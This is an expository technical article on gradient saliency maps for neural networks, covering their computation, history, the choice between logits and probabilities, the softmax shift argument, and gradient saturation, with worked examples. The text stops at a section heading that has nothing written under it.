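# Gradient saliency maps, from vanilla gradients to SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation

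## How a gradient saliency map is computed

A gradient saliency map shows how strongly one output of a neural network responds to a small change in each part of the input. If the network classifies photographs, the map is an image with the same height and width as the photograph. The more a slight change to a pixel would move the score of a chosen class, the brighter that pixel is in the map. These sensitivities are derivatives, and backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, can compute all of them in a single pass. The method also works on other inputs, such as the words of a text or the bases of a DNA sequence.

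The term "saliency map" had an earlier meaning in vision research. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) cites a 1998 definition by Itti and colleagues, in which the map records how conspicuous each location in the visual field is. A gradient saliency map instead describes one trained model, and it can mark a pixel that no person would notice.

### Logits, ReLUs and backpropagation

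A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. A neural network does this by passing the input features, a list of numbers, through a series of layers. For a colour photograph, the features are the red, green and blue values of every pixel. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, usually adds a constant called a bias, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. Without that function, the layers together would compute only a single weighted sum. Image classifiers commonly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. *Deep Learning* (2018), an introduction for applied mathematicians, defines ReLU(t) as max(0, t), which is t when t is positive and zero otherwise. A unit is active when the sum going into its ReLU is positive.

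The last layer produces one number per class, and these numbers are the logits. A logit can be negative, and the logits of an input need not add up to anything in particular, so they are not probabilities. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here z_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, it isn't needed to find the top-scoring class.

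Backpropagation is the chain rule of calculus, organised so that the calculation starts from the output. The computer first runs the network forward and stores the value of every unit. It then goes to the chosen output, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works back layer by layer. At each unit it adds up the signals that arrive from the units ahead, each multiplied by the weight of the connection. A ReLU has slope 1 when the unit is active and slope 0 when it is not, so it either passes the backward signal unchanged or blocks it. (At exactly zero the slope does not exist, and the usual convention is to block.)

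The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that computing a full gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function once, however many inputs the function has. Estimating the gradient by changing each input slightly and rerunning the network would take 150,528 extra runs for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

In training, backpropagation computes the derivatives of an error with respect to the network's weights, which the training algorithm then adjusts. Computing a saliency map leaves the weights unchanged and differentiates a class score with respect to the input. The two calculations share almost all their steps. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) notes that training stops the backward pass one layer before the image, because the image does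 not need to change, whereas a saliency map requires that last step. The result is the input gradient, which is the vector of partial derivatives of one output with respect to every input feature, evaluated at a particular input.

### The recipe

To make the plainest kind of map, a user does the following.

1. Choose the output to explain. This is usually the logit of the class that the network predicts, but any other class will do.
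2. Run the network forward on the input, then run backpropagation from the chosen logit all the way to the input. This gives one signed number per feature.
3. Reduce the three colour values at each pixel to a single value.
4. Convert the values to brightness or colour and display them as an image.

Recent work still follows these steps closely. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also defines the score as a logit when there are several classes. For the colour step, *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) adds up the absolute values of the three derivatives. Captum, a software library of attribution methods, likewise returns absolute values unless the user asks for signed ones.

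Computing a gradient saliency map requires no retraining or extra labels. But it requires access to the model's weights, so it cannot be done for a model that users can reach only through an interface that returns answers.

### Where the idea came from

Ranking inputs by derivatives is older than deep learning. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how researchers in fields such as medical diagnosis and ecological modelling used sensitivity analysis, which scored features by the squared derivative, (∂f/∂x_i)². *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) cites an example from 1995.

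*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) turned the derivative into a general method for explaining single predictions. Most methods of the time ranked features for a whole dataset, but Baehrens and colleagues wanted to know which features mattered for one data point. They argued that, among existing classifiers, only decision trees provided this information. Their "explanation vector" for a two-class model is the gradient of the predicted probability of the positive class. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its absolute value shows how steeply.

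Some classifiers output only a label, which has no useful derivative. For these, the group fitted a smooth stand-in to the classifier's labels and differentiated the stand-in. They did this for a classifier that labels each iris flower by its four nearest neighbours in the training data. The explanation vectors showed that, compared with *Iris versicolor*, *Iris setosa* has smaller petals and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A ranking for the whole dataset would have shown only that petal size matters. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they altered images of a "two" step by step along the explanation vector. In some cases the missing strokes appeared and the image became an "eight", but in others it never became one.

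Their test on chemical compounds is the most informative, because chemists already knew many of the substructures that affect the result. The model predicted whether a compound causes mutations in DNA from counts of 142 molecular substructures. The group trained it on 2,000 compounds, computed the gradient for each of 4,512 others, and ranked the substructures by their average derivative. Nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The tenth ranked 81st and occurred in very few compounds. Five substructures known to counteract mutagenicity had a mean rank of 138 out of 142.

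The gradients also reflected an exception to the general pattern. Epoxides, a group of substructures, tend to make compounds mutagenic, but researchers had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect. The derivative was just below zero for almost all steroids that contain an epoxide, and positive for almost all other compounds with one. This is good evidence that the gradient can recover what a model has learned about a particular case. The setting was favourable, though, because there were only 142 features and each one meant something to a chemist by itself, whereas a single pixel means little on its own.

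Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the method to deep image classifiers. They used a convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image, and trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their argument for the gradient starts from a linear model, whose score for class c is S_c(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image written out as a vector. In such a model the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. The score of a deep network is far from linear. Close to a given image I₀, however, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

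S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The derivatives take the place of the weights, and Simonyan and colleagues interpreted them in the same way. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels. They then averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

Unlike Baehrens and colleagues, Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit, not the probability. They gave their reason when describing a related technique in the same paper, which generates an image that maximises a class's score. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so maximising the probability may produce an image that has little to do with the class. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less clear.

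The researchers tested the saliency maps by using them to find objects. The brightest 5% of pixels in a map served as a sample of the object's colours, and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background's. A standard segmentation algorithm used these samples to separate the object from the background, and the researchers drew a box around the largest connected piece. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image, this procedure had an error of 46.4%. The winning entry, which learned from marked object locations, had an error of 29.9%. The group's own entry from the year before also used marked locations and had an error of 50.0%. These results suggest that the bright pixels fall on the object often enough to be useful, even though the network was trained without object locations. It is harder to say how much the maps contributed, since the segmentation step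 can use a few well-placed pixels to select a whole region of similar colour.

### Later methods

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, called a map made from the unmodified input gradient "vanilla", and the name is still used. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. Deconvnet, from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), and guided backpropagation both change how the backward signal passes through a ReLU. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual one. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT pass quantities other than the derivative back through the network. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer and produces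 a coarser map.

Occlusion, also from Zeiler and Fergus, uses no gradients. It covers one patch of the image at a time with a gray square and records how far the score drops. Bau (2024) notes in *Salience Maps* that this takes hundreds of model runs per image. Gradient methods have lasted largely because they are fast, and *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) recommends them for quick inspection and debugging.

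### A network small enough to work by hand

The whole calculation fits on a page if the network is small. Take one with two input features, x1 and x2, three hidden units, two classes, A and B, and no biases. The hidden units are

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h3 = ReLU(−x1)

and the logits are

A = h1 − 2h2 + h3
B = 3h1 − h2 + 3h3

Let the input be x = (2, 1). The sums going into the three ReLUs are 3, 1 and −2, so h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and h3 = 0. The logits are A = 3 − 2 + 0 = 1 and B = 9 − 1 + 0 = 8, so the network predicts class B.

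The backward pass for A starts with a signal of 1 at the logit. Multiplying it by the weights in the formula for A sends 1 to h1, −2 to h2 and 1 to h3. The signals pass through h1 and h2 because those units are active, while h3 is inactive and blocks its signal. The pass for B works the same way with the weights 3, −1 and 3.

| Hidden unit | Sum into the ReLU | Output | Signal from A: arriving, then passed on | Signal from B: arriving, then passed on |
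|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | −2, then −2 | −1, then −1 |
| h3 | −2 | 0 | 1, then 0 | 3, then 0 |

One step remains, from the hidden units to the input. The sum inside h1 has weights (1, 1) on the two features, and the sum inside h2 has weights (1, −1). Multiplying each passed-on signal by these weights and adding gives the input gradients:

for A: 1 × (1, 1) − 2 × (1, −1) = (−1, 3)
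for B: 3 × (1, 1) − 1 × (1, −1) = (2, 4)

Raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 confirms the first entries. It makes h1 = 3.1 and h2 = 1.1, so A falls from 1 to 0.9 and B rises from 8 to 8.2. As long as h1 and h2 stay active and h3 stays inactive, the network is linear, with A = −x1 + 3x2 and B = 2x1 + 4x2, so the Taylor approximation of Simonyan and colleagues is exact within that region. In a saliency map of absolute gradient values for B, the "pixel" x2 would be twice as bright as x1.

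The same network shows how much depends on the choice between logit and probability. Softmax gives class B a probability of about 0.9991 and class A about 0.0009. With the derivative of softmax, which *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) lists, the gradient of B's probability works out as the product of the two probabilities times the difference between the two logit gradients:

p_A × p_B × [(2, 4) − (−1, 3)] ≈ 0.0009 × (3, 1) ≈ (0.0027, 0.0009)

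Both entries are tiny because the predicted probability is already close to 1. The order has also flipped. The map of the logit marks x2 as the more important feature, but in the map of the probability, x1 counts for three times as much as x2. This is because raising x1 increases B's logit and lowers A's, while raising x2 increases both logits and so adds little to B's lead over A.

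## What an input gradient measures, and how that differs from evidence

Each entry of the input gradient is the coefficient of one feature in the first-order Taylor expansion of the chosen output f. If feature i changes by a small amount δ and the other features stay fixed, the output changes by about δ × ∂f/∂x_i. The entry therefore measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the feature, whereas people who look at a saliency map often want to know how much each feature contributed to the model's output.

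Simonyan and colleagues wrote that the derivative shows which pixels need to change least to affect the class score most, and that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. The first claim follows from the definition of a derivative, but the second is a guess about how trained networks behave, and it can be wrong.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Even in a linear model, the input with the largest gradient may not contribute the most to the prediction. Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in euros, as 300 + 10 × floor area + 20 × terrace area, with both areas in square metres. For a flat with 50 square metres of floor and 1 of terrace, the prediction is 820. The gradient is (10, 20) for every flat, even one with no terrace, so it ranks the terrace first. But the floor contributes 500 of the 820 euros and the terrace only 20. A landlord deciding which area to extend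 needs the gradient, but explaining to a tenant why the rent is 820 requires the contributions.

Contributions require a point of comparison. The floor's contribution is 500 euros compared with a flat that has no floor area, but it would be −100 compared with a 60-square-metre flat. Sarpong and Commey argue that every method that divides a prediction among the features needs such a reference, whether or not its users state it. The gradient doesn't need one because it doesn't divide up the prediction, but it does depend on units. If the terrace were measured in square centimetres, its derivative would drop to 0.002, while its contribution would still be 20 euros. Pixels all share one unit, so this problem rarely arises with images, but it does arise with tables of mixed measurements.

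The same difference appears in the small network from the previous section. The gradient of B's logit is (2, 4), so x2 has the larger derivative. But at the input (2, 1), multiplying each feature by its derivative gives 4 for both, so each supplies half of the logit's value of 8. A later section examines this calculation.

Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a network that correctly classifies a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. The bird's red comb and wattle are the evidence for "rooster". But a sensitivity map could highlight the flowers, which are not evidence of a rooster, because the score would probably rise if their pixels changed to reveal more of the bird. The example is more an illustration than a prediction about any particular map, since revealing the bird would take a large, coordinated change to many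 pixels, and a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes.

In their measured example, a photograph of a volcano, the gradient map gave large values to parts of the plain sky. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score among the pixels, marked the shape of the mountain. The group also found that scores fell faster when they scrambled image patches in the order given by relevance propagation than in the order given by the gradient map (this kind of test is discussed in a later section). Samek and Müller had helped to develop relevance propagation, and a method built to divide up a score has an advantage in a test that removes large patches. The volcano map is still good evidence that a network can be sensitive to pixels that nobody would call evidence for its answer.

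### Logit, probability or log-probability

A sensitivity is always the sensitivity of some output, and a classifier offers at least three for each class: the logit, the probability and the logarithm of the probability. The last is closely tied to training, since the usual training error, called cross-entropy loss, is minus the log-probability of the correct class. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

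log p_c = z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The derivative of the first term is the gradient of the class's own logit. By the chain rule, the derivative of the second term is the sum of exp(z_k) × ∇z_k over all classes, divided by the sum of exp(z_k). Each exponential divided by that total is a probability, so

∇ log p_c = ∇z_c − Σ_k p_k ∇z_k

The gradient of a class's log-probability is that class's logit gradient minus the average of all the classes' logit gradients, weighted by probability. *ECSEL* (2026) derives the same rule for proportional changes in features and concludes that a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds its weighted average effect on all the logits.

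In the small network, the weighted average is about (1.9973, 3.9991). Subtracting it from B's logit gradient, (2, 4), leaves a vector proportional to (3, 1), so x1 ranks first for the log-probability, as it did for the probability in the previous section. For class A, the gradient with respect to x2 is positive for the logit but negative for the log-probability. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.1 lifts A's logit from 1 to 1.3, but it also lifts B's from 8 to 8.4, so A becomes less likely.

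The gradient of the probability p_c is p_c times the gradient of the log-probability. At a single input, the two gradients point in the same direction, and their maps look identical once scaled to the same brightness range. The maps can differ when a method averages gradients over several inputs, because averaging the probability gradients gives more weight to inputs with a higher p_c.

Some researchers avoid both because the gradients shrink when the model is confident. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying inputs with missing parts, uses the logit for this reason. Rewriting the formula shows where the shrinking comes from:

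∇ log p_c = (1 − p_c) × [∇z_c − Σ_{s≠c} α_s ∇z_s], where α_s = p_s / (1 − p_c)

The weights α_s are the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to sum to one. Only the factor in front must vanish as p_c approaches 1. In the small network, that factor is 0.0009, while the bracket is exactly (3, 1). This shrinking is a problem for numerical precision and for comparing gradient sizes across inputs, but it doesn't change the ranking of pixels within one map. A user can avoid the factor by computing the bracket directly.

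Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, proposed using the bracket itself as an explanation, because people who ask why a model chose one class usually mean "why that class and not another". They tested it on nine image networks and 50,000 ImageNet photographs by nudging every pixel slightly in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. Nudges based on the bracket raised the target class's probability and the network's accuracy more than nudges based on the logit gradient did. Changes in the logit did not match changes in probability or accuracy. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the pattern, after correcting errors in the published equations and learning from Wang and Wang that the nudges had been three times as large as reported. The direction of the result is almost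 guaranteed, since a small step along a function's gradient increases that function, but the experiment shows that choosing the bracket over the logit gradient makes a clear difference in full-sized networks.

A second experiment used Grad-CAM, the coarser method, on photographs of birds for which the network gave substantial probability to two species. On average, the less likely species had 29% of the pair's combined probability. Wang and Wang kept only the regions that a map marked as favouring that species and blurred the rest. Its share rose to 41% with maps of the logit and to 78% with maps of the probability. When Eriksson and colleagues made both methods blur the same number of pixels, the shares were 46% and 76% respectively. A logit map of either species tends to highlight the whole bird, because most of the bird raises both logits. Subtracting the other species' map removes what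 the two maps have in common.

That shared part is useful for finding the object. Wang and Wang concluded that logit maps locate objects better and probability maps separate classes better. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) also found that gradient methods located the relevant region better with logits, although their overall results varied considerably between the two outputs. The choice "remains debated", according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), but much of the disagreement goes away once a user decides whether the map is for locating objects or separating classes.

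### The softmax shift

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) presents a more basic objection to logit gradients in four steps.

1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same.
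2. The number may vary from input to input. For any function g(x), a second network with logits z_c(x) + g(x) gives the same probabilities as the first on every possible input.
3. The logit gradients of the second network are ∇z_c + ∇g. Since g can be any smooth function, ∇g can be any vector at a given input.
4. An explanation of how a model classifies should be the same for two models that assign the same probabilities to every input.

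The gradient of a single logit therefore does not, by itself, explain how the model classifies. In the small network, adding g = 5x1 − 4x2 to both logits raises each by 6 at the input (2, 1). The logits become 7 and 14, and B still leads by 7. But the gradient of B's logit changes from (2, 4) to (7, 0), so a map that ranked x2 first now gives it no importance.

The first three steps are plain algebra, so a critic has to reject the fourth. Sarpong and Commey, for example, define the function to be explained as the logit itself. The two networks then compute different functions, so their maps should differ. This position is consistent, but it makes the map an explanation of a number that can change without affecting the classification, and few users of a classifier care about that.

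Lerma and Lucas (2023) built the second network in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They added up the activity in the top left corner of the last pooling layer of VGG19, a standard image classifier, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to all 1,000 logits. Grad-CAM maps of the logit then highlighted the top left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The predictions and the maps of the probability stayed the same. Further training would not repair the network, because the added term does not affect the loss. Someone could tamper with a shared model in this way without changing any of its answers.

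Lerma and Lucas chose their g deliberately, and ordinary training doesn't produce an arbitrary one. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the final layer's weight vectors over all classes. That sum keeps its random starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it towards zero. In practice, the average logit is therefore constrained by the starting weights and the penalty rather than by anything in the data about which class is correct.

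### Logits as an implicit density model

The shift argument leaves a puzzle. If logit gradients can be anything, why do the maps of ordinary networks often trace the object? Srinivas and Fleuret looked for an answer in a second reading of the logits. A probability density over images is a function that is high for typical images and low for unlikely ones. Any set of logits defines a joint density over images and classes:

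p(x, c) = exp(z_c(x)) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the total equal to one. Applying Bayes' rule to this density to get the probability of each class given the image returns the usual softmax, so the classifier is unchanged. If all classes are equally common, the logit of class c is, up to a constant, the log-density of images of that class, and

∇z_c(x) = ∇ log p(x | c)

On this reading, the logit gradient points towards images that are more typical of class c according to the network, but not necessarily towards what separates c from other classes. Adding g(x) to every logit changes how typical the image is overall but not its predicted class. Normal training doesn't require this density to be accurate. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that it nevertheless comes to resemble the real distribution of images, and that this resemblance gives the maps their structure.

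To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret deliberately changed the resemblance. Score matching fits a density by matching the gradient of its logarithm to that of the data. The data's gradient is unknown, but integration by parts removes it, leaving two quantities to minimise at the training images, the sum of the second derivatives of the log-density and half the squared length of its gradient. Roughly, the log-density should be flat at real images and curve downwards around them. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated the second derivatives from the average change in the logit when they added small random noise to an image, and they added a small penalty to keep training stable. For the opposite effect, they used "anti-score-matching", which increased the second derivatives up to a set limit. They also trained a model with a penalty only on the length of the gradient.

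All four models were 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers replaced the ReLU with a smooth substitute because a ReLU network has no curvature to adjust. To judge each implicit density, they started from random inputs and repeatedly followed the logit gradient uphill, then checked whether a separately trained classifier assigned the resulting images to the intended class.

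| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-length penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The maps changed as the hypothesis predicts. The score-matched and gradient-penalised models produced maps that followed the objects more clearly, and the anti-score-matched model produced the noisiest ones. The researchers also replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. The score-matched and gradient-penalised models kept the most accuracy, and the anti-score-matched model kept the least. Since the first two models might just tolerate damaged images better, the researchers then used each model's gradients to choose which pixels to replace, and tested the ordinary network on the resulting images.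 The models ranked in the same order. The trends were also the same on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes.

In that last test, the score-matched model's gradients were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels the ordinary network could do without. A map from another model can hardly show how the ordinary network computes its answer. It is more likely that better-structured gradients show where the object is, which helps identify unneeded pixels for any competent classifier. This supports Srinivas and Fleuret's main point, that such maps carry more information about images than about one model's decisions.

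The evidence that density is the cause is weaker. The gradient-length penalty isn't designed to fit a density, yet it gave the most recognisable images in the main comparison. Score matching also shortens gradients, and anti-score-matching makes the function more sharply curved, so smoothness could explain the results as well as density can. The ordinary network even gave noisy inputs a higher density than real photographs, which is hard to reconcile with a close resemblance to the data. The loss of almost six points of accuracy depends on the settings. With other settings, score matching reached 75.37% accuracy and 85.64% recognised images, although some settings produced worse images than ordinary training.

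Srinivas later revised the account with Bordt and Lakkaraju in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). They start from the idea that realistic images fill only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of possible pixel values. They prove that, for very small noise, a model's gradient lies along this surface exactly to the extent that the model ignores changes leading off it. They also prove that an ideal classifier's gradients lie only along the part of the surface that bears on the class. If cats and dogs appear in front of the same backgrounds, an ideal classifier's probabilities don't respond to the background, so it doesn't need to model backgrounds, whereas a full density would.

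The group trained networks to resist noise and compared their gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates the gradient of the log-density directly. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked, and then fell as accuracy fell. This fits their account, but they admit they cannot prove why robust training makes models ignore changes off the surface. The diffusion model is also only a stand-in for an ideal classifier.

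### Does another output escape the problem?

The simplest reply to the shift argument is to differentiate the log-probability, or the difference between two logits, instead of a single logit. In the gradient of the log-probability, g appears once in the class's own logit and once in the weighted average, and the two cancel. It also cancels in a logit difference. For example, the altered small network has logit gradients (4, −1) and (7, 0), and their difference is still (3, 1). A logit difference also avoids the shrinking factor, but the user has to choose a second class to compare against.

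Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour using the probability for these reasons. They add that the gradient of the correct class's probability is enough to determine how a feature affects the training loss, whereas using logits would require the gradients of every class. They make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which may work better with logits when the probability's gradient is close to zero.

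The reply fully answers the shift argument, but Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the gradient of the loss can be unreliable for other reasons. When the model is very confident, this gradient is close to zero, and small random effects of training can swamp it. It can also change greatly while the loss barely changes. Their example adds a fast, shallow wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative with respect to a feature can change by as much as 10.

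The wave objection is weaker than the shift argument because the wave slightly alters the model's outputs and requires a function with very fine ripples, whereas the shift leaves every probability exactly as it was and works with a smooth g. But the wave objection is also broader, because the wave affects the derivative of any output, including a logit difference. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation or, where users cannot avoid them, recommend models trained with score matching or a gradient penalty. Such training limits the ripples, while choosing a different output does not.

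## Features that matter but have zero gradient

In the rent example, the terrace had the larger derivative but contributed little to the prediction. Conversely, a feature can account for a model's whole output and still have a derivative of zero. Researchers call this saturation.

A model is saturated in a feature at a particular input when small changes to the feature don't affect the output, but removing the feature would. Removing a feature means setting it to its value in a reference input, also called a baseline. When features are redundant, the output may change only after other features are removed too. Researchers also use "saturated" loosely for cases where the derivative is tiny but not exactly zero.

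### Two examples

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a case with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, and after that it is flat. At x = 2, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the unit is inactive and the output is 1. Setting x to 0 makes the sum 1 and the output 0, so x accounts for the whole output. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, because the inactive ReLU blocks the signal of −1 that it receives in the backward pass.

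The second example, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje's *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), has two inputs that can stand in for each other:

g(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

At (1, 1) the inputs add up to 2, the output is 1, and both derivatives are zero. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion would also give both a score of zero. The output falls to 0 only when both inputs are removed.

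Saturation concerns the derivatives of a trained model's output with respect to its input, whereas the vanishing gradients that can hold up training are derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. In a deep network, backpropagation may multiply many slopes smaller than 1, so the weights in the early layers receive signals too weak to train them. Saturation can occur even in accurate models, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found with an image classifier in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. They hypothesized that the gradients of important features flatten only after the network has learned those features well and the input lies far from the boundary between classes.

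### Where flat regions come from

Inactive ReLUs cause the flatness in both examples. An inactive unit outputs zero, but this can still affect the result. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes a small network in which a hidden ReLU outputs 2 at the baseline (0, 0) and the network outputs 0.5. At (−1, −1), the ReLU is inactive and the network outputs 0.1. The two inputs lowered the output by switching the unit off, yet both have a gradient of zero there.

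Max-pooling layers, common in convolutional networks, keep only the largest value in each small group, so backpropagation passes the gradient only to that value. *IG2* (2024) gives the example of the function max(x1, x2 − 1) at (3, 3), where the output is 3 and the gradient is (1, 0). If x1 fell to 0, the output would still be 2 because of x2, even though x2 has zero gradient at (3, 3).

Sigmoid and tanh functions squeeze any number into a fixed range, so they level off at both ends. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time, uses them in the gates that control its memory. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out that a fully open or fully closed gate can matter a great deal even though its slope is close to zero. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested this with an LSTM whose saturation depended on one adjustable setting. When tanh was almost flat,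 gradient times input gave every symbol a score of zero. Softmax probabilities also level off when a model is confident, but this doesn't change the ranking of the features within one map.

Redundant evidence can cause saturation even when no single unit is at the end of its range. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, provide an example. Each position in a text gathers information from other positions. The network computes a score for each of them, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to one. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, consider two positions that hold the same information and have a weight of 0.5 each. If the score of one position falls, the softmax moves weight to the other, and the output stays the same. The derivative of the output z with respect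 to the score a_j shows why:

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Here s_k is the weight on position k, and g_k is the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. If all the positions with substantial weights have the same g, every term in the sum is zero or close to it, however large g is.

### Measurements in trained networks

Sundararajan and colleagues tested how common saturation is by dimming photographs, multiplying every pixel by a factor α between 0 and 1. They recorded the output of Inception, a 22-layer ImageNet classifier, as α rose. For all thirty randomly chosen photographs, the probability of the top class levelled off before the image reached full brightness, usually at about α = 0.2. The logits and the activity in the hidden layers levelled off too, so the final softmax cannot be the only cause.

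Two other networks also saturated, to different degrees. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the output was flat only from about α = 0.9 upwards. In an LSTM that predicts the next word, the curve was flat near full strength for almost all of the twenty test passages. After "the shareholders claimed more", this LSTM gave "than" a probability of 0.53. The gradient score was −0.0009 for "more" and 0.0054 for "claimed". Integrated Gradients gave "more" a score of 0.66, which makes far more sense because "than" often follows "more".

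The group's best-known example is a photograph that Inception classified as a reflex camera with probability 0.9938. Most of the bright pixels in the gradient map were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and the new map still highlighted mostly pixels outside the camera. In the gradient maps for dimmer versions of the photograph, the brightest pixels were on the camera. The blackout shows that the network could recognise the camera without the blacked-out background, but the gradients may still have been correct, since small changes to the background could still have affected the score more than small changes to the camera did.

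Another limitation of the dimming curves is that they can be flat at full brightness even when individual derivatives are large. The slope there is the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's value times its derivative, and large positive and negative terms can cancel.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found that this does happen. Using 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers, they located the α at which the logit had completed 90% of its rise. They then computed Integrated Gradients separately for the steep stretch before that point and the flat stretch after it.

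| Network | α at 90% of the rise | Size of flat-stretch scores relative to steep-stretch scores | Cosine similarity of the two sets of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.47 |

The flat stretch accounted for only a tenth of the logit's rise, but its scores were larger overall than those from the steep stretch. Its gradients were smaller but well above zero, and their effects mostly cancelled. They also pointed in a different direction from the gradients in the steep stretch, with low cosine similarity between the two (identical directions would give 1). The maps from the flat stretch looked noisier and were worse at separating the pixels needed for the classification from the rest. Saturation in image classifiers therefore does not usually leave a map blank. A vanilla gradient map is computed at the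 end of the flat stretch, so it can be full of detail that has little to do with the logit's rise.

Some tasks show little sign of the problem. Shrikumar and colleagues compared methods on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by erasing the pixels that each method identified as distinguishing one digit from another. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so they suggested that saturation is uncommon on MNIST.

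More recent measurements come mainly from language models, where researchers use gradients to estimate which internal components matter. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared such estimates with the actual effect of replacing each component in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model. The estimates missed many important components that feed into the attention softmax. Recomputing that softmax exactly, while still using gradients for the rest of the network, recovered most of them, which is good evidence that the flat softmax caused the misses.

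Edin and colleagues searched the top 1% of attention weights in several models for redundant positions. They found some in every input. The average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 across models and datasets, though these counts depend on the thresholds they chose. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, measured the gradient for one connection inside a language model along a path from one input to another, and found it was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. All three studies concern internal components. They show that the mechanism is common in language models, but not how often a saliency map misses an important word.

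### Must such a feature have a non-zero score?

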